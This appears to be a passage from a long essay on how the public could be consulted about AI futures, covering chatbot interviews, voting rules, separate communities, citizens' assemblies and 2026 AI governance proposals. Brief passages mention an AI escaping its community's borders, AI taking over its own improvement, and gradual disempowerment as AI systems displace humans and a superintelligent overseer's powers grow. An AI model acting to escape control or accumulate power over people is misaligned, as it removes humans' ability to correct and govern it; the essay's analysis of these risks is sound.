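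The deliberative polls, in which people spent an afternoon with others who disagreed, narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. The ten-minute chatbot conversations left it essentially unchanged. Opinions as a whole were slightly more spread out afterward, though not clearly more so than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test that explanation.

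All six models shifted opinions in much the same way, so switching to another company's model would be a weak check for bias. A better check would be to randomly assign half the participants to a chatbot interviewer and half to a fixed questionnaire, then ask everyone the same final questions. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. An interviewer that only asked questions would probably have less influence than the models in *DeliberationBench*, where participants were told to treat the model as a discussion partner.

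### The sponsor's interest

Anthropic designed the interview, built the interviewer and the model that sorted the answers, and chose which quotations to publish. It asked about hopes before concerns, and says that this may have led people to dwell on the positive. By contrast, the invitation from Engaged California (2026) listed worries before it asked for anyone's views. These worries included whether entry-level jobs would disappear and whether AI would widen the wage gap. The order can affect answers even when the organisers are sincere. Presenting hopes first to half the participants and worries first to the other half would have shown how much the order mattered.

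A sponsor can also let outsiders repeat the analysis by publishing its data. Anthropic released the transcripts of its 1,250 test interviews with the participants' consent, and Huang and colleagues published the votes and calculations from their study. But publishing data doesn't help with people the sponsor never reached or questions it never asked. Consulting the public through AI platforms, an idea of the political theorist Hélène Landemore, would reach far more people but also give the companies that run the platforms more control over the process.

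### Choosing tools for questions about whole futures

Researchers have tested these tools mostly on chatbots and ordinary political issues, where people can change one rule without changing the rest of their lives. Choosing among the four futures means giving up some things to get others, and Polis handles such tradeoffs badly. Ruth can agree both that everyone should have a secure income without working and that everyone should have work that other people need, but her votes won't show which she would give up. Polis is more useful earlier, for collecting conditions and reasons in people's own words, much as the Global Dialogues let participants vote on one another's reasons.

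A chatbot interviewer is well suited to finding out why someone rejects a future, because it can ask Ruth whether a guaranteed income would change her mind, and then whether being needed by her family would be enough. It should show her its record of her reasons and let her change it. But if the interviews are used to count how many people hold a view, the people interviewed should be a random sample rather than whoever has an account.

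The Habermas Machine could help an assembly draft a condition that most members already want, such as a right to have a person review an AI's decision. It is less suitable for choosing between the jobs and abundance futures, because the most widely acceptable statement might avoid the choice. Moral graphs have a different problem. A supporter of abundance may think it wise to outgrow the wish to be needed, while Ruth thinks it wise to see why that wish matters. A vote on which of them has grown wiser would repeat the original disagreement.

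Generative social choice is the most promising of these methods for reporting what people think about whole futures, because it does not require them to agree. If a fifth of the population wanted the limited-AI future, a list of five statements should include one in favour of it. The organiser would then need to have a fresh random sample rate the statements, since the model only estimated who would accept each one. A deliberative poll could use the same statements as its options, so that the futures discussed came from the public rather than the sponsor.

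## Combining conflicting answers

A list of statements can describe a disagreement fairly without settling it. A government that has to act also needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of such rules, known as social choice theory, to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century. Both men knew that sensible rules can produce different choices from the same preferences.

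Suppose that 100 people, including Ruth, rank three of the futures. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Abundance | Jobs | Limited AI |
| 35 | Limited AI | Jobs | Abundance |
| 25 (including Ruth) | Jobs | Limited AI | Abundance |

### Three rules, three winners

In a plurality election, where the future with the most first choices wins, abundance wins with 40, even though the other 60 people all rank it last. In a run-off between the top two futures, the limited-AI future beats abundance by 60 to 40, because Ruth's group prefers it.

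The jobs future gets the fewest first choices and so misses the run-off, but head to head it would beat abundance by 60 to 40 and limited AI by 65 to 35. It also wins under Borda's rule, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. Jobs scores 125, limited AI 95 and abundance 80.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of voting rules disagreeing. With the same 23 voters, three well-known rules produce three different winners, and two of the resulting rankings are exact opposites. In Ruth's case, the jobs future seems to have the best claim, since a majority prefers it to each alternative. But 75 of the 100 people rank another future first, so a supporter of abundance could fairly object that most people would be settling for it.

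People can also vote tactically. Under the run-off, supporters of abundance end up with the future they like least. If eight of them put jobs first instead, abundance drops out with 32 votes and jobs then beats limited AI. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting what they want.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he wanted a rule that turned people's rankings into a collective ranking and met five conditions:

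- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always yields an order from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options.

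Majority voting between pairs breaks the second condition. Suppose the 35 supporters of limited AI decide that, if the systems are coming anyway, they would rather have the high income than the job, so they move abundance up to second place. Abundance now beats jobs by 75 to 25, jobs beats limited AI by 65 to 35, and limited AI beats abundance by 60 to 40. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. Limited AI wins if the first vote is between abundance and jobs, but abundance wins if the first vote is between limited AI and jobs.

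Borda's rule breaks the last condition. We can see this by adding to the original rankings a second version of the limited-AI future, which differs only in which agency enforces the ban. Everyone ranks it just below the first version. With four options, first place is worth three points, and the original limited-AI future now beats jobs by 195 points to 190. Nobody has changed their mind about either of those two futures, so an organiser could change the result just by listing one future twice.

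The theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble. It therefore doesn't prove some political theorists' conclusion that the will of the people is an illusion. In the original case, the three futures lie on a line from most AI to least, and nobody puts the middle one last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot produce a cycle when everyone's preferences fit such a line, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found in 2013 that deliberative polls tended to bring people's rankings closer to fitting a single line. That is a good reason to deliberate before voting, though it is hard to say where the separate-communities future belongs on the line from most AI to least.

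AI companies already use an aggregation rule, perhaps unintentionally, when they train chatbots. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better and fit a model that scores every answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions these scores put the answers in the same order as Borda's rule. The method therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. It is also sensitive to near-copies, which are common because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In practice it can do worse than Borda, because the scoring model has to generalise from limited data and can rank an answer below one that everyone liked less. An organiser who uses such a model to predict opinions about the four futures should at least check that it respects unanimity.

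Halpern and colleagues also describe using a lottery to pick the winner when there is a cycle. In the cycle above, the recommended odds would be 50% for limited AI, 30% for abundance and 20% for jobs. No other lottery would beat this one by majority vote, on average. A lottery could suit a chatbot, which answers a contested question many times and can vary its answers, but few people would let a single draw settle the future of the economy.

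### Asking how strongly people feel

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show how much people care. Suppose the organiser now asks the 100 people to rate the jobs future and the separate-communities future out of 10.

| | Jobs | Separate communities |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance supporters (40) | 6 | 10 |
| Limited-AI supporters (35) | 5 | 3 |
| Jobs supporters (25) | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 6.65 | 7.55 |
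| Lowest group | 5 | 3 |

The limited-AI supporters give separation only 3 because they object to the most capable systems existing anywhere, even in someone else's community. Separation still has the highest average score. If the aim is instead to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, jobs wins by 5 to 3, and it would still win if that group had one member instead of 35.

Averaging treats one person's 3 as equal to another's. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's satisfaction, which is why he used rankings. That seems too strict, since we compare people's gains and losses whenever we decide who needs help most. But people use scales differently and can exaggerate. If the limited-AI supporters wrote 0 instead of 3, separation's average would fall to 6.5 and jobs would win.

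Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median, the middle rating, resists this sort of exaggeration. The median is 10 for separation and 6 for jobs, whatever low number the 35 write down. But it would also stay the same if those 35 people sincerely thought separation a catastrophe, so it leaves out too much for a decision this serious.

Organisers who want to avoid ratings could ask each person to make more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per person, organisers cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between two passionate camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

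### Bargaining, and what happens without a deal

The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950, for people who must either agree or live with the consequences of not agreeing. Each option's score is the product of everyone's gains compared with no agreement, and the option with the highest score wins. For the same total gain, the score is higher when the gains are more even. If two people gain 2 each, the score is 4, but if one gains 3 and the other 1, it is 3.

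Nash's rule also avoids Arrow's worry about comparing the strength of different people's preferences. If Ruth rated the options out of 100 instead of 10, every product would be ten times larger and the same option would win.

With 100 people, the products are enormous, so the table also gives their hundredth roots, which come in the same order.

| Value of no agreement | Jobs | Separate communities |
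|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 6⁴⁰ × 5³⁵ × 10²⁵ (root 6.40) | 10⁴⁰ × 3³⁵ × 10²⁵ (root 6.56) |
| 2 for everyone | 4⁴⁰ × 3³⁵ × 8²⁵ (root 4.30) | 8⁴⁰ × 1³⁵ × 8²⁵ (root 3.86) |

Separation wins narrowly if failing to agree is worth 0, and jobs wins if it is worth 2. The ratings are the same in both rows, but the rule multiplies the groups' gains over the fallback, so the result depends on the fallback. With a fallback of 0, moving from jobs to separation multiplies the abundance supporters' gain by 10/6 and divides the limited-AI supporters' gain by the same factor, 5/3. Separation then wins because abundance supporters outnumber limited-AI supporters, 40 to 35. (If each group counted as one party, the two options would tie at 300.) With a fallback of 2, the same move doubles the abundance supporters' gain but cuts the limited-AI supporters' gain to a third, from 3 points to 1. The winner changes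 when the fallback is worth about 0.85.

Nobody knows what failing to agree about AI would be worth. It might lead to war or to a muddle much like the present, and it would probably be worse for some groups than for others. If companies kept building, for example, no agreement might be worth 5 to the abundance supporters, 2 to Ruth's group and 0 to those who want limited AI. Separation then wins easily, with a root of 4.70 to 2.95.

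This may realistically describe how negotiations go, because people who can do without a deal can hold out for a better one. But it is a much less attractive definition of success, since it rewards whoever has the power to proceed alone. An organiser who uses Nash's rule should announce the fallback before collecting the ratings, and show how the winner would change under other fallbacks.

### The case for separate communities

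Letting groups live apart seems to avoid the need to combine their answers. Nozick imagined that anyone could create a world by describing it, and that its inhabitants could leave to create their own. A world would last only if nobody in it preferred another that would also last. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that the real-world equivalent is a community where no member would rather belong to a different one. Because people value different things, there would be many such communities.

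Nozick also argued that we know too little to design the best society in advance. He asked readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether the reasons we smile at them also apply to us. If communities compete for members, people can find out what suits them by trying it. This argument fits the AI transition well, since nobody has lived in a future of abundance and surveys about it are unreliable.

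Recent writers have revived the idea for a world with advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend markets and democracy as the best institutions even for the far future. They picture layers of government in which larger territories have weaker rules, with a few constitutional ground rules keeping the peace among communities that otherwise govern themselves. *The technology of liberalism* raises the concern that AI will by default give more help to people who want to maximise one thing than to people who want to live and let live. Conitzer and colleagues similarly consider having different AI systems for groups that want different things, but warn that the systems might conflict.

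Separation can't satisfy everyone, though. Bader shows that we can count on satisfying people's wishes together only when those wishes are about their own community. The 35 limited-AI supporters have a wish about every community. Nozick called people who would force their ideal on others "imperialistic", and his framework would stop them. That label is unfair to someone who fears that a neighbour's AI could escape or that its owners could invade. This person is worried about their own life, so their objection is not simply an external preference. The organiser could ask the 35 how they would rate separation if they were sure no danger could cross the border. If they said 8, every group would like separation at least as much as the jobs future, and the dispute would be over. If they still said 3, they would be objecting to how other people live.

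### Who enforces the right to leave

Someone has to stop a community from trapping its members or conquering its neighbours. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that this enforcer must be able to overrule every community, and that nobody can leave its jurisdiction. It would probably also need AI at least as capable as the most advanced community's. People who had moved away to escape powerful AI would then depend on it for their safety.

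Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about institutions. They argue that Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly predicted a crisis because he did not foresee how liberal societies would respond, for example with welfare states. This is a fair warning against confident predictions of doom, but industrial workers could strike, and their employers needed them back. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that one benefit of democracy is that it lets the rich commit to sharing, which lowers the risk of revolution. Rulers with automated factories and police would have less reason to fear a revolution. *Give AIs a stake in the future* raises a similar economic worry that if AI outcompetes people at everything, people's whole share of the future will depend on today's laws and property rights surviving. It proposes giving AI systems their own reasons to uphold those laws, which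 might work, but people would then be relying on the systems' interests not changing.

A legal right to leave may also be of little use in practice. Bader notes that people may stay in a community only because moving costs too much, so a community can be stable even if its members are unhappy. Children are the hardest case. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents, whose religion restricts modern technology, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. That protected the community's way of life but made it harder for the children to choose another. A limited-AI community might want a similar exemption from teaching its children to use AI.

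### Whether slower communities survive

Israel's kibbutzim, farming communities that shared their income equally, are a real-world test of whether an unusual way of life can compete. In the 1970s about 6% of Israeli adults lived in one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, and Nozick took this as a sign of how few people would choose socialism if they had a decent alternative. The economist Ran Abramitzky later found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, many kibbutzim gave up equal sharing. A jobs community next to an abundant one could similarly lose the people whose skills it most needed, as they left for higher incomes.

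The Amish show that a community that chooses to produce less need not decline. Their numbers have doubled roughly every twenty years, because they have large families and most of their children stay. But they live under the protection of a state that tolerates them, and they can buy land. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade will move resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. In a market, that means whoever will pay most, and a community that produces less will often be outbid. It would need land and resources that outsiders could not buy, and this would restrict the market Goldstein and Salib want to preserve.

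Even a secure jobs community might not give Ruth what she wants. Machines across the border could make tables for her neighbours more cheaply, and customers she kept only through an import ban wouldn't really need her. Similarly, if the abundant community found a cure, a jobs community could import it, leaving its own researchers with little to do, or refuse it and let patients die. Being needed depends on what other people could get elsewhere, so separating the communities can't fully secure it.

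The 25 jobs supporters gave separation a 10, presumably because they imagined a community just like the jobs future. If they thought about imports and lowered their rating to 6, separation's average would fall to 6.55 and jobs would win. Some Amish furniture makers sell to outsiders who could buy factory tables but prefer handmade ones, so Ruth might still find customers, though it's unclear how many carpenters they could support.

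### Agreeing only on what counts as failure

People who disagree about what the best future is may still agree on what would ruin the future. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests two goals that could serve as minimum conditions: preventing an autocracy after AGI, and delaying events that would force civilisation onto a single path. An organiser could put such conditions to a vote and adopt those that a supermajority supported.

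Suppose the organiser asks the same 100 people whether each of four things would by itself make a future a failure. These figures are invented too.

| Enough to make a future a failure | Abundance supporters (40) | Limited-AI supporters (35) | Jobs supporters (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people can't get food or medical care | 38 | 33 | 24 | 95 |
| Citizens can't remove those who govern them | 36 | 34 | 24 | 94 |
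| No stranger needs anyone's work | 4 | 21 | 20 | 45 |
| Someone, somewhere builds AI beyond human ability | 2 | 32 | 8 | 42 |

With a two-thirds threshold, the top two conditions pass, and both are worth having. The condition about removing governments would rule out a comfortable dictatorship, which an average of satisfaction ratings might score highly. But the abundance future could meet both conditions, so the list wouldn't help Ruth. At 40%, all four would pass, and both abundance and separation would count as failures. A low threshold lets a minority forbid what most people want, but raising it favours people who want few limits on AI.

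One reason to require more than a simple majority is that a high enough threshold prevents voting cycles. In the cycle described earlier, the three majorities were 75, 65 and 60, which add up to 200. They can't add up to more, because nobody with a consistent ranking can be on the winning side of all three votes. At least one majority must therefore be two-thirds or smaller, so a rule that requires more than two-thirds can't produce a cycle among three futures. For four futures, the threshold is three-quarters.

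A similar problem can affect a list of conditions. Suppose a third of people insist on conditions A and B, a third on B and C, and a third on A and C. Each condition has two-thirds support, yet nobody wants all three, and perhaps no possible future could meet them all. The organiser should therefore hold a final vote on the whole list and check that at least one possible future meets every condition. Requiring majority support within each main group would also be sensible, for much the same reason that Polis scores statements across groups.

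Advocates of minimum conditions usually assume that people agree more about disasters than about ideals. *Mapping Positive Visions* makes this claim, and a commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* calls it empirical, but neither offers data. The surveys described earlier give it mixed support. The split between the jobs and income societies in the Global Dialogues suggests that ideals divide people. But in Bryson Gillette's survey, people were no more likely to see possible extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI than to see ending scarcity as a good reason to build it. Not everyone even considers human extinction a disaster, since a few thinkers would welcome AI successors that replaced humanity.

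Much of the apparent difference between how far people agree about disasters and about ideals may come from how people pose the two questions. A single feature, such as famine, is enough to make a society a disaster, but an ideal society has to be good in every respect. If 90% of people agreed on each of ten features of a good society, and their disagreements were unrelated, only about 35% would agree on all ten. People might then disagree about the ideal even though they agreed about each part of it as much as they agreed about famine. Some features, such as nobody having to work, are also ideal to some people and disastrous to others.

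A fair test would compare single features of similar importance. The organiser could describe 20 of them, such as secure incomes, elected governments and work that others need, then ask half the sample whether a future must have each one to count as good, and the other half whether its absence would make a future a failure. If people in the second half agreed with one another more, that would be evidence for starting with failures. If the two halves showed about equal agreement, the organiser could still use minimum conditions to remove the worst futures, but would have no reason to expect that step to be easier than the rest.

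## Giving the result authority

Suppose the organiser's 100 people have agreed that citizens must always be able to remove those who govern them, and that a majority prefers the jobs future to the abundance future. An AI company could read the result and go on building as before. A supporter of abundance could ask why they should give up money and medicine because other people want to be needed. Both want a reason to accept a decision they dislike but, unlike the supporter, the company may be able to ignore it.

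### Fairness, results and shared reasons

The organiser may need more than fairness to justify the result to the voter. Everyone had an equal say, which made the procedure fair, but the philosopher David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a coin toss is fair too. Most people would not let a coin choose among the four futures, so they must expect a vote to do better than chance.

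Getting the best results doesn't give someone the right to rule, though. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows what Ruth ought to eat has no right to lock her fridge. Similarly, an AI company might be right that people would be happier in the abundance future and still have no right to impose it. Estlund thinks a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, and if that claim about the procedure is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. His model is the jury trial, after which a jailer should hold a convicted prisoner even if the jailer privately thinks the jury got it wrong.

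Other philosophers look for reasons that everyone could accept. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Iason Gabriel applied a similar idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers need only find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, not the true moral theory. To find them, designers might look to existing agreement on human rights, hold a vote, or ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Ruth or a cancer patient would probably insist on a secure income and a government that people could remove, but it is much less clear which of the four futures they would choose.

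Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They consider three ways of giving values to AI systems: crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings, and written constitutions. They argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a system's controversial judgments as either likely to be right or politically legitimate. For example, the thousand Americans who contributed to a constitution for Anthropic's model had no special moral insight, and nobody had authorised them to decide for Ruth.

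A public consultation can meet part of this objection. It can give the losers an equal chance to be heard, a published answer to their arguments, and a date for another vote, which is useful only if that vote could still change something. It can't prove to them that the majority is right.

### Whether everyone else should defer to an assembly

Most people will never sit in an assembly, so they need a reason to accept what its members decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues that they may not have one. The members resemble the public when they arrive, but they learn and argue, and many change their minds, so by the end they no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent. Someone who stayed at home can't assume that they would have reached the same conclusion, and can't vote the members out. Lafont calls following such a group blind deference.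 She would still use assemblies to challenge majorities, warn the public, or put neglected issues on the agenda.

Hélène Landemore defends assemblies chosen by lottery in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that voters already defer to elected politicians, who tend to be richer and better educated than they are, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve. She adds that people need not defer blindly to an assembly if it meets in public, takes outside suggestions, and sends its most important proposals to a referendum.

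In a thousand-seat world assembly, though, each person's chance of serving would be only one in 8.2 million. The referendum is a better reply, but anyone who gives it concedes much of Lafont's point, because the authority then comes from the voters.

The Canadian province of British Columbia tried this combination. In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 people recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7, or 95%. In the referendum the following year, 57.7% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% the government required. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39%. The 37-point gap between the assembly and the first referendum is roughly what Lafont would predict. But researchers found that voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to back its proposal, so at least some people seem to have had a reason to trust it.

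Survey experiments suggest that people care about the procedure but care more about the result. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments and found that liking a decision was by far the strongest influence on accepting it. Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger (2023) showed more than 2,000 Germans randomly varied descriptions of citizens' forums and found that respondents were wary of giving such forums the final say. In a survey of 15 western European countries, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that support for assemblies depended partly on whether people expected to like the outcome.

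Any test of whether people accept a decision more readily from an assembly than from ministers should report separate results for those who didn't get the decision they wanted. Suppose that 60% of people get the decision they wanted, and 90% of them accept it whoever made it. Of the other 40%, suppose that 30% accept the decision if ministers made it and 40% do if an assembly made it. Overall acceptance then rises by only four points, from 66% to 70%, although it rises by ten points among those who wanted a different decision. Even separate results wouldn't show whether people should accept the decision, because a government could win acceptance by misleading them.

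### Who decides in December 2026

No consultation currently has authority over the pace or direction of AI, and companies still make many of the main decisions themselves. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also described voluntary steps by Anthropic and wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which would leave that judgment to Anthropic.

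Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to this arrangement even if Amodei is sincere, because his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection also applies to Anthropic's rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. "People remain in control" is a success criterion that many participants in the deliberative polls might well support, but a company wrote it and could change it.

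The American government has mostly relied on promises. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, but *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that between 55% and 77% of Americans in five polls this year thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

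Congress could change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model is released |
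| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues note that requiring approval would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, so companies are already less free than "voluntary" suggests. Companies also try to shape the law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers for being much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

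These bills would move power from executives to officials, whom voters can at least influence through elections. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that governance must also be representative and transparent. Congress could partly achieve this by requiring the regulator to consult a citizens' assembly before it sets a limit on the growth of capabilities, and to publish its reasons if it departs from the assembly's advice.

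### A consultation through AI platforms

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a faster route in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would prefer years of in-person meetings but doubts there is time, so her plan has three tiers that run at different speeds.

1. AI systems ask enormous numbers of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the answers yield a short draft constitution, with results broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible.
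2. People around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene it.

If time runs out, the world will at least have the draft. Companies would have to help with the first tier because only they can reach so many people. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. Even if nobody used more than one of these, these companies would still miss about five billion people.

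Landemore admits that a draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But women had to campaign for generations to get the vote, and the people left out of the first draft may not have that long if AI changes the economy within a decade.

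The companies' control over the process is a more serious problem. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading AI models with people in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Such models might also summarise people's answers in more secular or individualist terms. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but acknowledges that a few laboratories would still control them all. The companies also have a direct interest in the answers, because people might say that nobody should build more powerful systems. An independent body could at least write the questions, hold the raw answers and choose who analyses them.

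No court would enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many states violate but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She would add penalties for states that refuse to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable access to chips and computing power. These penalties would work best against countries that depend on others for chips. The United States, whose companies design the leading chips, would lose much less by refusing, and it is one of the two states whose refusal would matter most.

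### An assembly on the pace of AI

The following month, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made a narrower proposal. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help slow the race. Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for it.

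Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 1.6 on average, so it races. If inspections raise its confidence to 70%, slowing down is worth 2.8, so it slows down without being forced. Landemore and Tang argue that this takes both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors who are hired by a laboratory and judge it by the laboratory's own thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

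The argument fails if a country thinks winning the race would be better than a shared slowdown. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 5, the country would race even if it were certain the rival would slow down, and no witness could help. Hendrix quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly also can't see inside a data centre. It could judge inspectors' evidence, perhaps more credibly than a rival state could, but only if governments let the inspectors in.

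The United Nations is the obvious convenor for either proposal. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In July 2026, Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens in the next round of that dialogue. Including them would give an assembly a body to report to, though that body would have no power over the companies.

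### From advice to binding force

An organiser can seek several degrees of authority for the result between having it ignored and having it obeyed, each requiring more of the decision-maker than the last.

| Degree | What the decision-maker must do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | The Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | Easy to ignore |
| Duty to reply | Publish reasons by a set date | Ireland's assembly on abortion | A polite refusal is enough |
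| Duty to review | Formally reconsider the decision | The EU's "yellow card" | The decision may stay the same |
| Referendum trigger | Put the proposal to all voters | British Columbia's assembly | Slow, and the wording can sway the result |
| Binding force | Carry out the decision | A jury in a criminal trial | Lafont's objection applies in full |

The EU's yellow card procedure lets national parliaments object that a proposed EU law covers something member states should handle themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that if parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, but may then keep, amend or withdraw it. A similar procedure could suit AI. If an assembly objected to a planned release, the regulator would have to reconsider its decision, and the release would wait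 until it had done so.

A duty to reply seems enough for most questions about how products should work. A decision that later voters could not undo, such as putting an AI system permanently in charge of a public service, should require a referendum. Binding force is most defensible for minimum conditions that a large majority has endorsed, and a legislature should write those conditions into law. A company would then obey them for the same reason it obeys other laws, whatever it thought of the assembly.

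A decision-maker may do what a consultation asked, but for other reasons, as with Ireland's AI strategy for health care. National parliaments first triggered the yellow card in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposed law on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the member states' governments did not support it.

A company could provide better evidence by publicly promising in advance to postpone a release for six months if fewer than half of a random sample accepted it after deliberating. If the sample rejected the release and the company postponed it, even though the delay clearly hurt the company, few people would doubt that the sample's decision was the reason. Internal documents could also show what the company had intended to do.

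A regulator that makes many similar decisions could run an experiment to test whether an assembly influences them. Suppose it sends ten of its next 20 draft decisions, chosen at random, to an assembly, and then changes six of those ten but only one of the other ten. If the assembly had no effect, at least six of the seven changes would be among the decisions sent to it only about 3% of the time. This wouldn't work for a choice among the four futures, because that choice can't be repeated.

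### Losing the power to change one's mind

A community that chose the abundance future might later want to reverse the choice and find that it couldn't. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen without a coup or a rebellious AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them, which they may never have noticed.

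Each step could be sensible on its own. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that uses AI advisers makes better decisions. But the losses of human influence reinforce one another, because those who control automated wealth can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Some states that live on oil revenue show the danger. They can neglect their citizens' wishes because they don't depend on their taxes.

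People in the abundance future could still vote, but a vote has force only if soldiers, officials and companies carry out the result, and machines would do much of that work. A large majority might vote for the jobs future and be unable to make anyone obey. Voting might be enough if people acted early, using loyal AI advisers to notice what was happening and resist it.

The problem would be worse if people could not understand those in charge. Rost argues that theories of legitimacy assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can assess a central bank by its record on inflation, for example, and legislators can question and replace its governors. Rost then imagines a well-meaning superintelligent system with a narrow constitutional role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People must periodically renew this role and may override the system, but it still fails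 four of six tests that political theorists apply to powerful institutions.

Better design might address two of the failures. If people relied on one system, a single fault could be disastrous, but several systems checking one another could reduce that risk. The system's powers would also tend to grow, because legislatures would give it more work, people would use crises to justify exceptions, and the limits of its role would be unclear. Independent courts might contain that growth. Rost thinks the other two failures need new theory. People couldn't judge reasons they couldn't follow, and even a kind system would dominate them if it could interfere in their lives and they couldn't effectively contest this.

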